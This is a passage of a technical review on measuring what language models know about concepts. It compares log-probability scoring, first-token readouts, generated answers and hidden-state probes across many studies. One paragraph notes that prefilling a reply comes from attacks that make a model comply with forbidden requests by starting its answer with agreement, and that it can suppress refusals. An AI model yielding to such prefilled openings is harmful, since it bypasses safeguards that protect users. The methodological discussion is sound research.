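The design of COMPS shows why string scoring suits the study of concepts. Misra and colleagues scored only the property phrase, such as "can fly", which is identical in both sentences of a pair. String scoring can test a property of any length, whereas a fill-in-the-blank test such as "Ravens can ___" usually allows only one word and has many correct answers. Because COMPS did not ask models any questions, its results cannot show that probabilities work better than questions.

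The researcher also controls how fine a distinction the test requires. For "has striped patterns", the correct concept was a zebra, and Misra and colleagues paired it with:

- a horse, its closest relative in a taxonomy
- a deer, which shares the most listed properties with it
- a giraffe, whose name occurs in the most similar contexts
- a bat, chosen at random

The 22 models were right in 68 percent of pairs on average. The best model, GPT-J, got all four comparisons right for only 53 percent of concepts and properties, compared with the 6 percent expected from guessing.

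The models averaged 69 percent accuracy with the invented animals, but not all of their correct answers show that they extended a robin's properties to a wug that is a robin. They also got 41 percent of these items right when they had failed the corresponding plain item, which means they preferred "can fly" for the wug without having preferred it for a robin over a penguin. Misra and colleagues then added a distracting sentence, so that the models read that a wug is a robin and that a dax is a penguin, and tested whether "can fly" was more probable for the wug or for the dax. Accuracy dropped to 47 percent, no better than chance, and GPT-J fell as much as 26 points below chance. Larger models of GPT-J's type were more easily misled by whichever animal came last.

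This result complicates the claim that a probability comparison tests the distinction itself. The models didn't have to interpret a question or follow a format, yet one additional sentence was enough to hide whatever they had shown before. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, and newer models may well be less affected by the added sentence, but any probe that needs a context can have this problem.

### Task demands and model size

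If questions hide a model's abilities because answering them is itself difficult, they should hide more in weak models than in strong ones. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) takes this idea from developmental psychology. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the name, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Psychologists call such extra requirements *task demands*.

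Hu and Frank tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and compared a more demanding method with a less demanding one in four areas. For number patterns and trick puzzles, the more demanding method required the model to write the answer, while the other only required it to give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the question is how much the coat costs. The tempting answer is $3, but the correct one is $1.50. For word prediction and grammar, they compared asking the model a question with measuring its probabilities directly, much as Hu and Levy had.

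The less demanding method generally gave better results, but its advantage shrank as models grew. This link between model size and the method's advantage was statistically significant in every area except the trick puzzles, where larger models tended to favour the tempting answer. Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, on the number patterns and word prediction at ten stages of its training. The less demanding methods revealed each ability earlier, and the gap between methods later narrowed but did not close.

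A model can give the correct answer a higher probability than a wrong one and still not write it. Suppose the correct answer, "$1.50", has a probability of 0.10, "$3" has 0.05, and the rest is spread over odd replies, the most likely of which has 0.20. In a forced choice between the two prices, the model would choose correctly, but under greedy decoding it would write that odd reply.

The case for probabilities should be weaker for the best current models if the gap between the two methods closes as models improve. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) found that the gap reverses in larger models. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, they tested 21 open models of up to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 grammatical minimal pairs, both by scoring the sentences directly and by asking about them with eight prompts. Models below 70 billion parameters did better by direct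 probability, while those with 70 billion or more did better when asked.

So Hu and Levy's finding about accuracy does not hold for large recent models, at least in grammar, but their finding about disagreement does. Song and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two methods agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was about 0.25, so two methods can both score well on a test like this and still make largely different mistakes. If each method were right on 85 percent of pairs, for example, they would agree on 74.5 percent by chance alone, and a kappa of 0.25 would mean they agreed on about 81 percent.

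How much the reversal weakens the case depends on why accuracy mattered. Hu and Levy, and Kauf and colleagues, took higher accuracy as a sign that log-probabilities reveal more of what a model knows. By that standard, questions now reveal more of what large models know. Song and colleagues instead define a model's knowledge of language as the probabilities it assigns to strings, so accuracy can count neither against the method nor in its favour. That definition is hard to dispute for word prediction, where the probability of the next word is the object of study. It is much less secure for concepts, because whether a model treats penguins as birds is a different question from how often "bird" follows "A penguin is a", and researchers have to argue that the two are connected.

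### Whether models can report their own probabilities

Song and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a model's answers depend on access to its own probabilities. Any model resembles itself more than it resembles others, so its answers could match its own probabilities better than another model's even without such access. The researchers therefore included very similar models in their comparison, such as versions of the open model OLMo 2 that differed only in their initial random seed, and base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model.

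One study correlated each model's answers with its own direct probabilities and with those of every other model, using the 294 sentence pairs that had produced some disagreement. No correlation exceeded 0.25, even when both measurements came from the same model. Correlations were higher between more similar models, but a model's answers predicted a nearly identical model's probabilities about as well as its own. The result was the same for the largest models and in a second experiment with 4,000 word-prediction items. Half of those items were nonsense or random words, chosen so that models couldn't agree just because they knew the correct answer.

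The answers were mostly correct, and they gave some information about how language models in general score sentences. But Song and colleagues found no sign that a model draws on its own distribution when it answers. For concepts, this means that a model's statement that penguins are unusual birds may be accurate about penguins, and even about most language models, without being based on how that particular model treats them.

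*Looking Inward* (2024) had seemed to show the opposite. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that each predicted itself better than a different model trained on the same facts could. Song and colleagues give that training and the lack of a control for similarity as possible reasons for the difference. For some properties of long replies, even the trained models did no better than guessing the most common behaviour, and they had no advantage in predicting whether a hint would sway their own answers. The question is still open for the strongest closed models, which Song and colleagues could not include because their method needed the logits.

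### Competence and performance

Hu and Levy adapt the distinction between competence and performance to language models. They treat the probabilities a model assigns to strings as its competence and its replies to prompts as its performance. A wrong reply may then mean that the model could not use its competence.

The linguist Roni Katzir had already argued that the distinction between competence and performance does not apply to these models. People who make an agreement error can correct it when they have more time or attention, so the error is weak evidence of what they know about grammar. A language model with fixed parameters computes the same distribution every time it is given the same context. Katzir concludes that a model's failures must come from its competence, because "further time and resources are of no use" to it (quoted in Hu and Levy).

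Hu and Levy reply that a model's probabilities can contain information that is missing from its answers. Their view also fits the fact that models often correct their errors when the prompt includes examples or when they write out their reasoning first. The effect of written reasoning has become more important since 2023 because reasoning models produce it by design, and the extra text helps them roughly as extra time helps a person.

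Katzir is right that the computation is fixed once the context is fixed. But the direct method and the question give the model different contexts, and Falcon's probabilities can separate plausible from implausible events while its answers do not. It is fair to say that Falcon lacks competence at answering questions about plausibility, but it would be wrong to conclude that it has no information about which events are plausible.

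Hu and Levy's version gives one kind of context, the bare string, a special status. But their own Mandarin result shows that a question can reveal an ability that a bare string does not, and so does the instruction-tuned Mistral's result on the unlikely swaps. They say that a negative result from questions is not conclusive, and the same seems true of probabilities. Success by either method is better evidence than failure by one, provided the items rule out simpler explanations.

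Hu and Levy also see advantages in prompting. They recommend it for open-ended replies and step-by-step reasoning, and point out that it lets linguists and psychologists without programming skills test models themselves. They add that some questions, such as which of two sentences is more plausible but less well formed, have no obvious translation into string probabilities. They tried only three kinds of prompt, without worked examples, and accept that examples might bring the two methods' results closer together.

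## The case for reading generated answers

Someone who asks a chatbot about penguins reads its reply and doesn't see the probability it assigned to the word "bird". Researchers who prefer generated answers conclude that the reply is the behaviour worth studying, and that a probability matters only as far as it predicts what the model will write.

That prediction can fail at the first word with instruction-tuned models. A model may open its answer to a multiple-choice question with "Sure!", explain before it chooses, or decline to choose. A researcher who compares the first-token probabilities of "A", "B" and "C" may therefore be comparing three tokens that the model was unlikely to produce there.

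This objection applies to the method of asking a model a question and measuring the probability of the first token of its answer. Hu and Levy's direct method avoids it by scoring bare sentences. But most researchers who want probabilities from a closed model have to use the question method, because the interfaces no longer return probabilities for text the user supplies.

### How often the first token and the reply disagree

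In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured the disagreement in six instruction-tuned models: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, and the larger Mixtral. They used 414 questions about public issues from Pew Research Center surveys, along with MMLU, a large set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They gave each model every question ten times, with the options in a different order each time.

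They also varied how strictly the prompt constrained the reply. The loosest instruction asked the model to select one of the options. A stricter one told it to give only a single letter, and another told it to start its answer with a single letter. The last version asked for one option and showed an example of the format ending in "Answer: C".

For the first-token readout, the researchers took the option letter with the highest log-probability. For the text readout, they generated a reply with greedy decoding and used a classifier to identify which option the model chose or whether it refused. They built the classifier for the opinion questions by labelling 2,070 replies by hand and training a copy of Mistral 7B on part of them. It agreed with the human labels on 99 percent of the replies held back for testing. Searching the replies for an option letter got only 55 percent right, so a study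 that relies on a simple text search can misread many answers.

On the opinion questions, the two readouts disagreed 66.2 percent of the time for the smallest Llama 2 and 13.3 percent for the largest. The results on MMLU, where the prompt asked for a single letter, were similar:

| Model | Readouts disagree | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
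| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The generated answers scored higher than the log-probabilities for every model, though by less than two points for the last four. The older Mistral's two scores are less than a point apart, yet the two methods gave different options on about one question in seven. This disagreement matters for a concept probe because its results depend on which items the model groups together.

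Refusals caused much of the mismatch on the opinion questions. The smallest Llama 2 model refused just over half of them, while the largest refused fewer than a tenth. Unless the options include a refusal, no answer letter corresponds to one, so the first-token readout gives an opinion even when the generated answer is a refusal. However, a considerable share of the mismatches did not involve refusals.

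When the prompt included the example that ended in "C", the first-token readout for Llama 2 70B chose C about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent under the instruction to start with a letter. The written answers were spread much more evenly. When Wang and colleagues changed the example's ending to "A/B/C", both readouts shifted towards A and B, so the example affected the written answers too.

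### Stability under small changes

A second paper by some of the same researchers asked which readout holds up better when the question changes in ways that should not matter. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, took MMLU questions and added typing errors, swapped letters or words, and reordered the options. They measured how much the answers varied by their entropy, which is 0 when a model always gives the same answer and rises as its answers spread out. Reordering the options had the largest effect:

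| Model | Readouts disagree | Entropy, first token | Entropy, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The text answers were clearly steadier than the first-token answers except in Mistral, whose replies nearly always began with the letter of the chosen option. In another test, the researchers added three options, such as "I do not know". The first-token answer then changed on up to nearly 70 percent of questions in the Gemma and Llama models, much more often than the text answer. In Mistral, both changed on about a quarter of questions.

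Some of this steadiness comes from refusals, because a model that always refuses is perfectly consistent. The smallest Llama 2 refused all 895 questions in MMLU's "Moral Scenarios" category, so its text output received a perfect score there for not favouring any option's position. But refusals cannot explain the result for Gemma, which rarely answered outside the options and still gave steadier answers in text.

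The cause of a mismatch can also be superficial. Gemma usually began by repeating the word "Answer:", so its choice came at the third token, while the Llama models began with a space. Reading the later token instead made the probabilities slightly steadier, though still less steady than the generated answers.

### Evidence from newer models

All of these models are at least two years old, and nobody seems to have repeated either experiment exactly on models from 2025 or 2026. Several newer studies address some of the same questions, all using open models.

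In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) checked how often a model's most probable first token was a valid option letter. On MMLU, it was for 85.9 percent of questions with Qwen 2 7B, 10.7 percent with Phi-4 and 9.5 percent with Llama 3.1 8B. Their basic prompt did not specify a letter-only answer, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier mismatch rates, but they show that the problem persisted in models released after Llama 2.

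Yet when the same researchers took the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer, Llama 3.1 got 63.1 percent of the questions right, far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The letters' relative probabilities can therefore be informative even when the model would have started its response with a different token.

*Survey Response Generation* (2025) compared eight ways of getting survey answers from ten open models, which had to predict how a described person would respond. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues presented the options as words or letters, in the original or reverse order, and measured agreement across these formats with a version of kappa. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, kappa was 0.27 for first-token probabilities and 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then classified its own reply. When the model had to write one of the permitted options inside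 a fixed format, kappa was 0.74, so most of the gain did not depend on letting it write freely. In the smallest models, free text was the less stable of the two, at 0.20 against 0.34.

A first token can also have a probability near 1 and carry almost no information about the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995 on a set of school mathematics problems. The model solved the problems about equally often when forced to start with one of the next 19 candidates instead, so the high probability mostly reflected how it usually begins an answer.

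### When the options create the opinion

Another objection to forced choice, separate from the problems with first tokens, is that the options may leave out what the model would otherwise have written. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined this with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". The test allows four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models, ten used prompts meant to make the model pick an answer.

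When Röttger and colleagues showed ten models the four options without requiring them to choose one, four of the models never chose. The model that chose most often did so for about three quarters of the propositions. The researchers read 100 of the replies in which a model had not chosen an option. Of these, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 included arguments for both sides.

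Stronger instructions, including one that added "or I will lose my job", made GPT-3.5 choose an answer most of the time but had little effect on GPT-4. The choices also depended on the wording. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". Its answers reversed in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions.

The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 and a version of Mistral 7B to write about the propositions, for example in a blog post. GPT-3.5's position changed on 19 propositions and Mistral's on 23. In every case, the model had agreed under most wordings of the multiple-choice question but disagreed in most of the free-form texts.

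Röttger and colleagues read generated text in both conditions, so their result is evidence against forced choice and only indirectly against probabilities. But option probabilities also depend on a given set of options. If the researcher rescales the four probabilities to sum to 1, even a model that would have written that it has no opinion will appear to hold an opinion.

The free texts are also an imperfect measure of opinion. Their prompts still required a clear stance, and writing a blog post puts the model in a different role. Small changes to these prompts also reversed GPT-3.5's position on 13 propositions and Mistral's on 10. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend limiting any claim about a model's values to the setting in which the model was tested.

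*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the questionnaire because its fixed format makes it practical to compare many models, and presents the results as positions on this test rather than as unconstrained political reasoning. That seems reasonable for comparisons, and the same reasoning applies to concepts. If asked whether a virus is alive, a model might write that it depends on the definition. A Yes/No probe would record only a preference for one word, which could be useful for comparing viruses with bacteria but would miss that the model treats the question as open.

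### Repairing the probability readout

Defenders of probabilities can reply that the first token is only one place to measure them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no other probability readout. There are several ways to improve the method, but a closed interface allows only some of them.

The simplest approach is to add up the probabilities of an answer's listed spellings, such as "Yes" and "yes". *MORABLES* (2025), a study of moral reasoning about fables, found that the option letters were consistently among the 20 tokens that GPT-4o's interface returned.

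Adding up spellings does not help when different answers begin with the same token. "Adam" could be the start of Adam Smith or of Adam Lambert, an example from *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026). *Full-option scoring* avoids this by applying the chain rule to the whole answer. If one answer is the beginning of another, the researcher also has to include the probability that the answer stops there, as *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) does in a study of how models pick numbers:

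$$P(\text{answer}) = p(\text{stop} \mid x_1, \dots, x_L) \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Suppose a model rates how typical a robin is of birds from 1 to 10, and its tokenizer splits numbers into digits. The model gives "1" a probability of 0.40 as the first token. After "1", it stops with probability 0.25 and writes "0" with probability 0.75. The rating 1 then has a probability of 0.10, and the rating 10 has a probability of 0.30 if the model always stops after it. Reading only the first token would assign the full 0.40 to the rating 1, although 0.30 of it belongs to the rating 10.

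Another repair, often called *prefilling*, is to write the opening words of the model's reply, such as "My answer is:", and read the probabilities of the next token. When Cappelletti and colleagues prefilled a longer phrase, the share of MMLU questions on which Llama 3.1's top token was a valid letter rose from 9.5 to 99.3 percent. Its accuracy, measured by comparing only the letters' probabilities, rose from 63.1 to 68.4 percent. Adding an instruction to the prompt instead raised accuracy only to 63.7 percent.

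The method is unreliable for some models. Phi-4 still began its answer with a valid letter on only 41.2 percent of questions. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, a version of Mistral 7B assigned a probability of less than 1 in 10,000 to any valid number after a fixed start.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, recommend checking the total probability of the permitted answers before trusting comparisons among them. They showed models a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. Qwen3 4B tended to answer the multiple-choice question first; one full reply was "A" followed by "50" on the next line. The permitted numbers had almost no probability at the first token, and a score computed from them predicted a reader's success no better than chance.

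When the reply was fixed to start "Out of 100 such readers, about", the numbers held most of the probability in the typical case for all nine models tested. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the chance that a question the reader got right received a higher forecast than one the reader got wrong rose from 49 to 62 percent. The forecasts were still weak, so a readout can be inaccurate even when the expected answers hold most of the probability. A readout can also be useful when they hold very little. In a separate test, models judged whether their own answers to trivia questions were true. The words "True" and "False" had almost no probability, but comparing their probabilities still identified correct answers well.

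| Repair | When the interface returns log-probabilities only for generated tokens |
|---|---|
| Adding up spellings | Possible for spellings in the returned list |
| Full-option scoring | Possible only if the researcher can obtain a probability for each token in turn |
| Fixing the start of the reply | Possible only if the interface continues a reply that the researcher has begun |
| Reading the choice where the model writes it | Possible |

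Interfaces can differ in whether they continue a reply the researcher has begun. A researcher can test this by submitting half a sentence as the model's turn and checking whether the model completes it or starts a new one. Guo and colleagues caution that their measurements do not cover models available only through such interfaces, because they needed probabilities for tokens and positions of their choosing.

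The last repair in the table requires no special access. If the model writes "Sure! The answer is B", the interface also returns probabilities for the alternatives to "B" at that position. But those probabilities depend on the words the model has already written. If it explained its choice first, the letter may be nearly certain by then, and its probability will be a poor measure of how close the decision was.

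Refusals are harder to correct for, because a fixed start to the reply can suppress them. Cappelletti and colleagues took the technique from attacks that make a model comply with a forbidden request by starting its reply with agreement. A fixed start can therefore produce a tidy distribution over answers to a question the model would have declined, even though no ordinary user would receive those answers. If the study is about what users encounter, the researcher should record the refusal as the result.

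Probabilities can also provide information that the generated text does not. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* examines cases in which greedy decoding started with a wrong token even though tokens that could begin the correct answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2. The wrong token's probability rose with model size in instruction-tuned models but stayed near 0.3 in base models.

### One item, two answers

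Take an invented case. A researcher asks a closed model how typical a bird the penguin is and offers three options: A for typical, B for untypical, and C for not a bird. The interface returns these first-token probabilities:

- "A" = 0.55
- "The" = 0.22
- "B" = 0.15
- "C" = 0.01

The first-token readout favors A over B by 3.7 to 1, but the model's greedy reply is "A penguin is a bird, but an untypical one, so the answer is B."

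The total probability of the three letters is 0.71, so the check that Guo and colleagues recommend does not detect a problem. The reply shows that "A" is the first word of a sentence rather than an answer choice. Cappelletti and colleagues call this *misinterpretation*, and Guo and colleagues saw it in Llama 3 8B, which could begin a reply with "A clever question!"

The probabilities at the second token show how much of the 0.55 belongs to option A. After "A", the interface gives "penguin" a probability of 0.90 and a full stop 0.08, so the probability of option A as a complete answer is 0.55 × 0.08 = 0.044. To get the probability of a full stop after "B", the researcher samples replies at temperature 1 until one begins with "B", which takes about seven attempts on average. If that probability is 0.96, option B has a probability of 0.15 × 0.96 = 0.144 and is now 3.3 times as likely as A.

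The corrected odds match the written answer, but they cover only the single-letter replies, which make up about a fifth of the probability. In the remaining replies, the model writes a sentence first and may choose either option at the end. The researcher can read a sample of those replies, or rerun the item with the options numbered 1 to 3 so that no label is also an English word.

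## The case that neither output is enough

Some researchers argue that neither probabilities nor text can show how a model represents a concept, even when the two agree. Two models can produce the same outputs from different internal states, and a model can compute something that appears in neither its probabilities nor its text. On this view, a claim that a model represents penguins as unusual birds needs evidence from its hidden states, which only the company that owns a closed model can obtain.

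Researchers usually look for that evidence with a *hidden-state probe*, a small classifier that takes a hidden state and predicts a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. (A concept probe, by contrast, is a set of test items.) Most hidden-state probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries. A logit is also a weighted sum of those entries, but its weights are fixed. Researchers fit a probe's weights to labelled examples and can use a probe at any layer.

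### What a pair of tokens measures

At temperature 1, the log-odds of two tokens, such as "bird" and "fish", is the dot product of the final hidden state *h* with the difference between their vectors, *wᵢ* − *wⱼ*, plus the difference between their offsets. It measures how far *h* extends in the direction of *wᵢ* − *wⱼ*, multiplied by the length of that difference vector and shifted by a constant. Each pair of reported tokens gives one linear measurement of the last layer. An outsider knows which tokens they are but not the direction, because the company keeps the token vectors private.

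*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that a researcher can recover a model's final hidden state, up to a linear transformation, from as many independent log-odds as the state has entries. The same relation lets outsiders infer the hidden state's size from log-probabilities. But a list of *k* tokens gives only *k* − 1 independent log-odds, so an interface that returns 20 tokens gives 19 per position. Even a small open model such as OLMo 2 7B has a hidden state with 4,096 entries.

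The measurements also miss any information the hidden state holds in other directions. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) followed the open Pythia models through training and found that a probe could tell a singular subject from a plural one before the model's own output expressed the difference. The probe and the output relied on different directions in the hidden state, and the model began to express the subject's number once those directions lined up. Combining hidden states from early in Pythia-1B's training with the output matrix from the end of training raised accuracy on simple agreement from 80 to 92.5 percent, although the gain depended on the coordinates used.

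The log-odds also does not show how earlier layers produced *h*. A model could favour "bird" after "A penguin is a" because it combined several facts about penguins or because "penguin" and "bird" often occur together. The log-odds could be the same in both cases.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much of the information in a model's hidden states survives in its logits. They showed three open vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked whether a particular object, such as a blue sphere, was present. Linear probes on the hidden states could predict almost everything about a scene, including the colours of objects the question did not mention. The logits for "Yes" and "No" mostly contained information that affected the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the picture. Probes given more logits could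 also recover the size and material of the object in the question and, to some degree, properties of other objects.

The answer to a Yes/No question thus gives very little information about a model, while a longer list of log-probabilities can contain much that the answer does not. A researcher could train a similar classifier on the log-probabilities a closed model returns, which would recover some of this information without access to hidden states.

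### Different representations behind the same predictions

If two models give every token the same probability in every context, their final hidden states must be related by an invertible linear transformation, according to a theorem set out in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025). Such a transformation can stretch, rotate or skew the space but cannot flatten it. The theorem assumes that the hidden states have the same number of entries in both models, and that the hidden states and token vectors vary in that many independent directions.

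Such a transformation preserves whatever a linear probe can read, because a researcher can adjust the probe's weights to compensate. It does not preserve distances. Take two invented models whose hidden states have only two entries:

| | Penguin | Robin | Trout | Distance, penguin to robin | Distance, penguin to trout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | 1 | 2 |
| Model 2 | (4, 1) | (8, 1) | (4, 3) | 4 | 2 |

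The first entry of every hidden state is four times as large in Model 2, and the first entry of every token vector is a quarter as large, so the two models produce identical logits. No prompt could distinguish them, yet the penguin is nearer to the robin in one and to the trout in the other. This is a problem for inferring distances between concepts from outputs. Distances measured inside a model also call for care, since here they can change without affecting the model's predictions.

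Real models never match exactly, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that a near match guarantees much less than an exact one. They measured the match with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average difference between two models' log-probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities. They constructed pairs of models that agree on the most probable token in every context, but whose hidden states are arranged so differently that no linear transformation turns one set into the other. As the token vectors get longer, the top token's probability approaches 1 and the divergence approaches 0, but the hidden states don't change. The models still differ in the log-probabilities of very unlikely tokens, which hardly affect the average.

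In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers compared logits instead, so that unlikely tokens count as much as likely ones. They proved that when two models' logits are close enough, their final hidden states are approximately related by a linear transformation. In their experiments, image classifiers trained to imitate another classifier's probabilities could match its predictions but lose attributes that a linear probe could read in the original. Those trained to imitate its logits preserved these attributes better.

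These results favour log-probabilities over generated text, because unlikely tokens carry information about the last layer but almost never appear in a sample. However, top-k truncation removes those tokens from the log-probabilities too. The theorems also cover only the last layer, so two models could match there and differ in every earlier layer.

Evidence from trained language models is less direct. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) compared models whose predictions correlated well with the words people chose to complete sentences such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". The models' hidden states were very different, and their predictions developed differently from layer to layer. However, fitting human data similarly well is a much weaker condition than having nearly the same outputs. Larger models may also differ less than the theorem allows. In the 2025 experiments on synthetic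 data, wider networks tended to be more alike in both their predictions and their hidden states.

### Knowledge that the outputs miss

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models have more factual knowledge than their outputs express. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question *q* with a set *R* of right answers and a set *W* of plausible wrong ones, a scoring method *S* receives

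$$K_q = \frac{1}{|R|\,|W|} \sum_{r \in R} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}\left[S(q, r) > S(q, w)\right]$$

*K* is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher score. A model has *hidden knowledge* if some score computed from its internal states gives a higher average *K* than every score computed from its output probabilities.

The first two output scores were the probability of the whole answer and that probability adjusted for the answer's length. The third was the probability the model gave to the affirmative option when asked whether a proposed answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe, which used the model's hidden state for a question and answer to estimate the chance that the answer was correct.

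Instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B each answered about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the known right answer if it was missing, and had another model label every answer as right or wrong.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's scores were as follows, with both "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" counted as right:

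| Answer | Probability of answer | Adjusted for length | Judged correct | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | **3 of 8** | **2 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

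The probe ranked every pair correctly, though it gave even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being right. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

The probe had the highest average *K* for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its *K* was 40 percent higher than that of the best output score, ranging from 14 percent higher for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. For 7.2 percent of questions, the model produced no right answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the known answer a probability below 0.01, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2 percent under greedy decoding to 23.7 percent, because many right answers were never sampled.

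Gekhman and colleagues gave the probe an advantage by training it on 2,000 questions with labelled answers, while the output scores had no training. Some of the gap may therefore reflect what a classifier can learn from labels. Their definition of hidden knowledge also requires the internal score to beat every possible output score, but they tested only three. A classifier trained on many output probabilities might narrow the gap.

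Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the logits. They asked Qwen3 0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" to all 1,200. Its log-odds of "YES" over "NO" still ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 89 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for a hidden-state probe. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 98 and 99 percent. The smaller model's log-odds were all above zero, and moving the cutoff raised its accuracy from 50 to 81 percent without access to the hidden states.

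This explains why the text was uninformative, but not the gap in *Inside-Out*, because *K* depends only on how answers are ranked, and adding a constant to every log-odds leaves the ranking unchanged. The gap instead reflects a difference in how well the log-odds and the probe rank answers. That difference was small for these logic problems, but larger for obscure facts and for a task about an ant moving on a grid. On short paths in the ant task, the log-odds ranked a true final position above a false one 59 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the probe.

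On longer paths, neither the probe nor the model's output did much better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, and Villuri and colleagues concluded that the model had no hidden answer. Someone without access to the model's internals could not have concluded this, because a model that computes the answer in a direction that doesn't affect its output looks the same to them as one that never computes it.

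### Grammaticality in the hidden states

A sentence's probability also depends on things other than grammar, such as how common its words are and how plausible the described event is. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, asked whether hidden states distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences more cleanly. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made damaged copies by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. They then trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token to tell the originals from the damaged copies.

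The researchers tested six base models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, on material not used to train the probe. BLiMP consists of minimal pairs, and CoLA of single sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable. SyntaxGym groups related sentences, but the researchers scored them individually. They compared the probe with the average log-probability per token. For single sentences, they calculated the chance that a random acceptable sentence scores higher than a random unacceptable one, so guessing gives 0.5. The ranges below cover the 95 percent confidence intervals for all six models.

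| Test | Log-probability | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, accuracy within pairs | 0.75–0.80 | 0.80–0.88 |
| BLiMP, single sentences | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA, single sentences | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, single sentences | 0.49–0.56 | 0.55–0.71 |

Log-probabilities lost most of their advantage over guessing when the sentences were not in minimal pairs, which is a strong reason to use such pairs in any study that relies on log-probabilities. Within pairs, they were still more accurate than the probe for some kinds of grammar. For agreement between a noun and a pronoun such as "themselves", their accuracy was 98 or 99 percent in every model, compared with 90 to 98 percent for the probe. They also did better on ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can supply.

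Wang and colleagues then gave the probe each sentence's log-probability as an additional input, but this did not consistently improve its results on any of the three tests. The probe probably already had most of the useful information, since a separate probe could explain 51 to 73 percent of the variation in log-probabilities from the hidden states. Even so, the first probe's scores and the log-probabilities were only weakly to moderately correlated, with rank correlations from 0.09 to 0.47 depending on the model and test.

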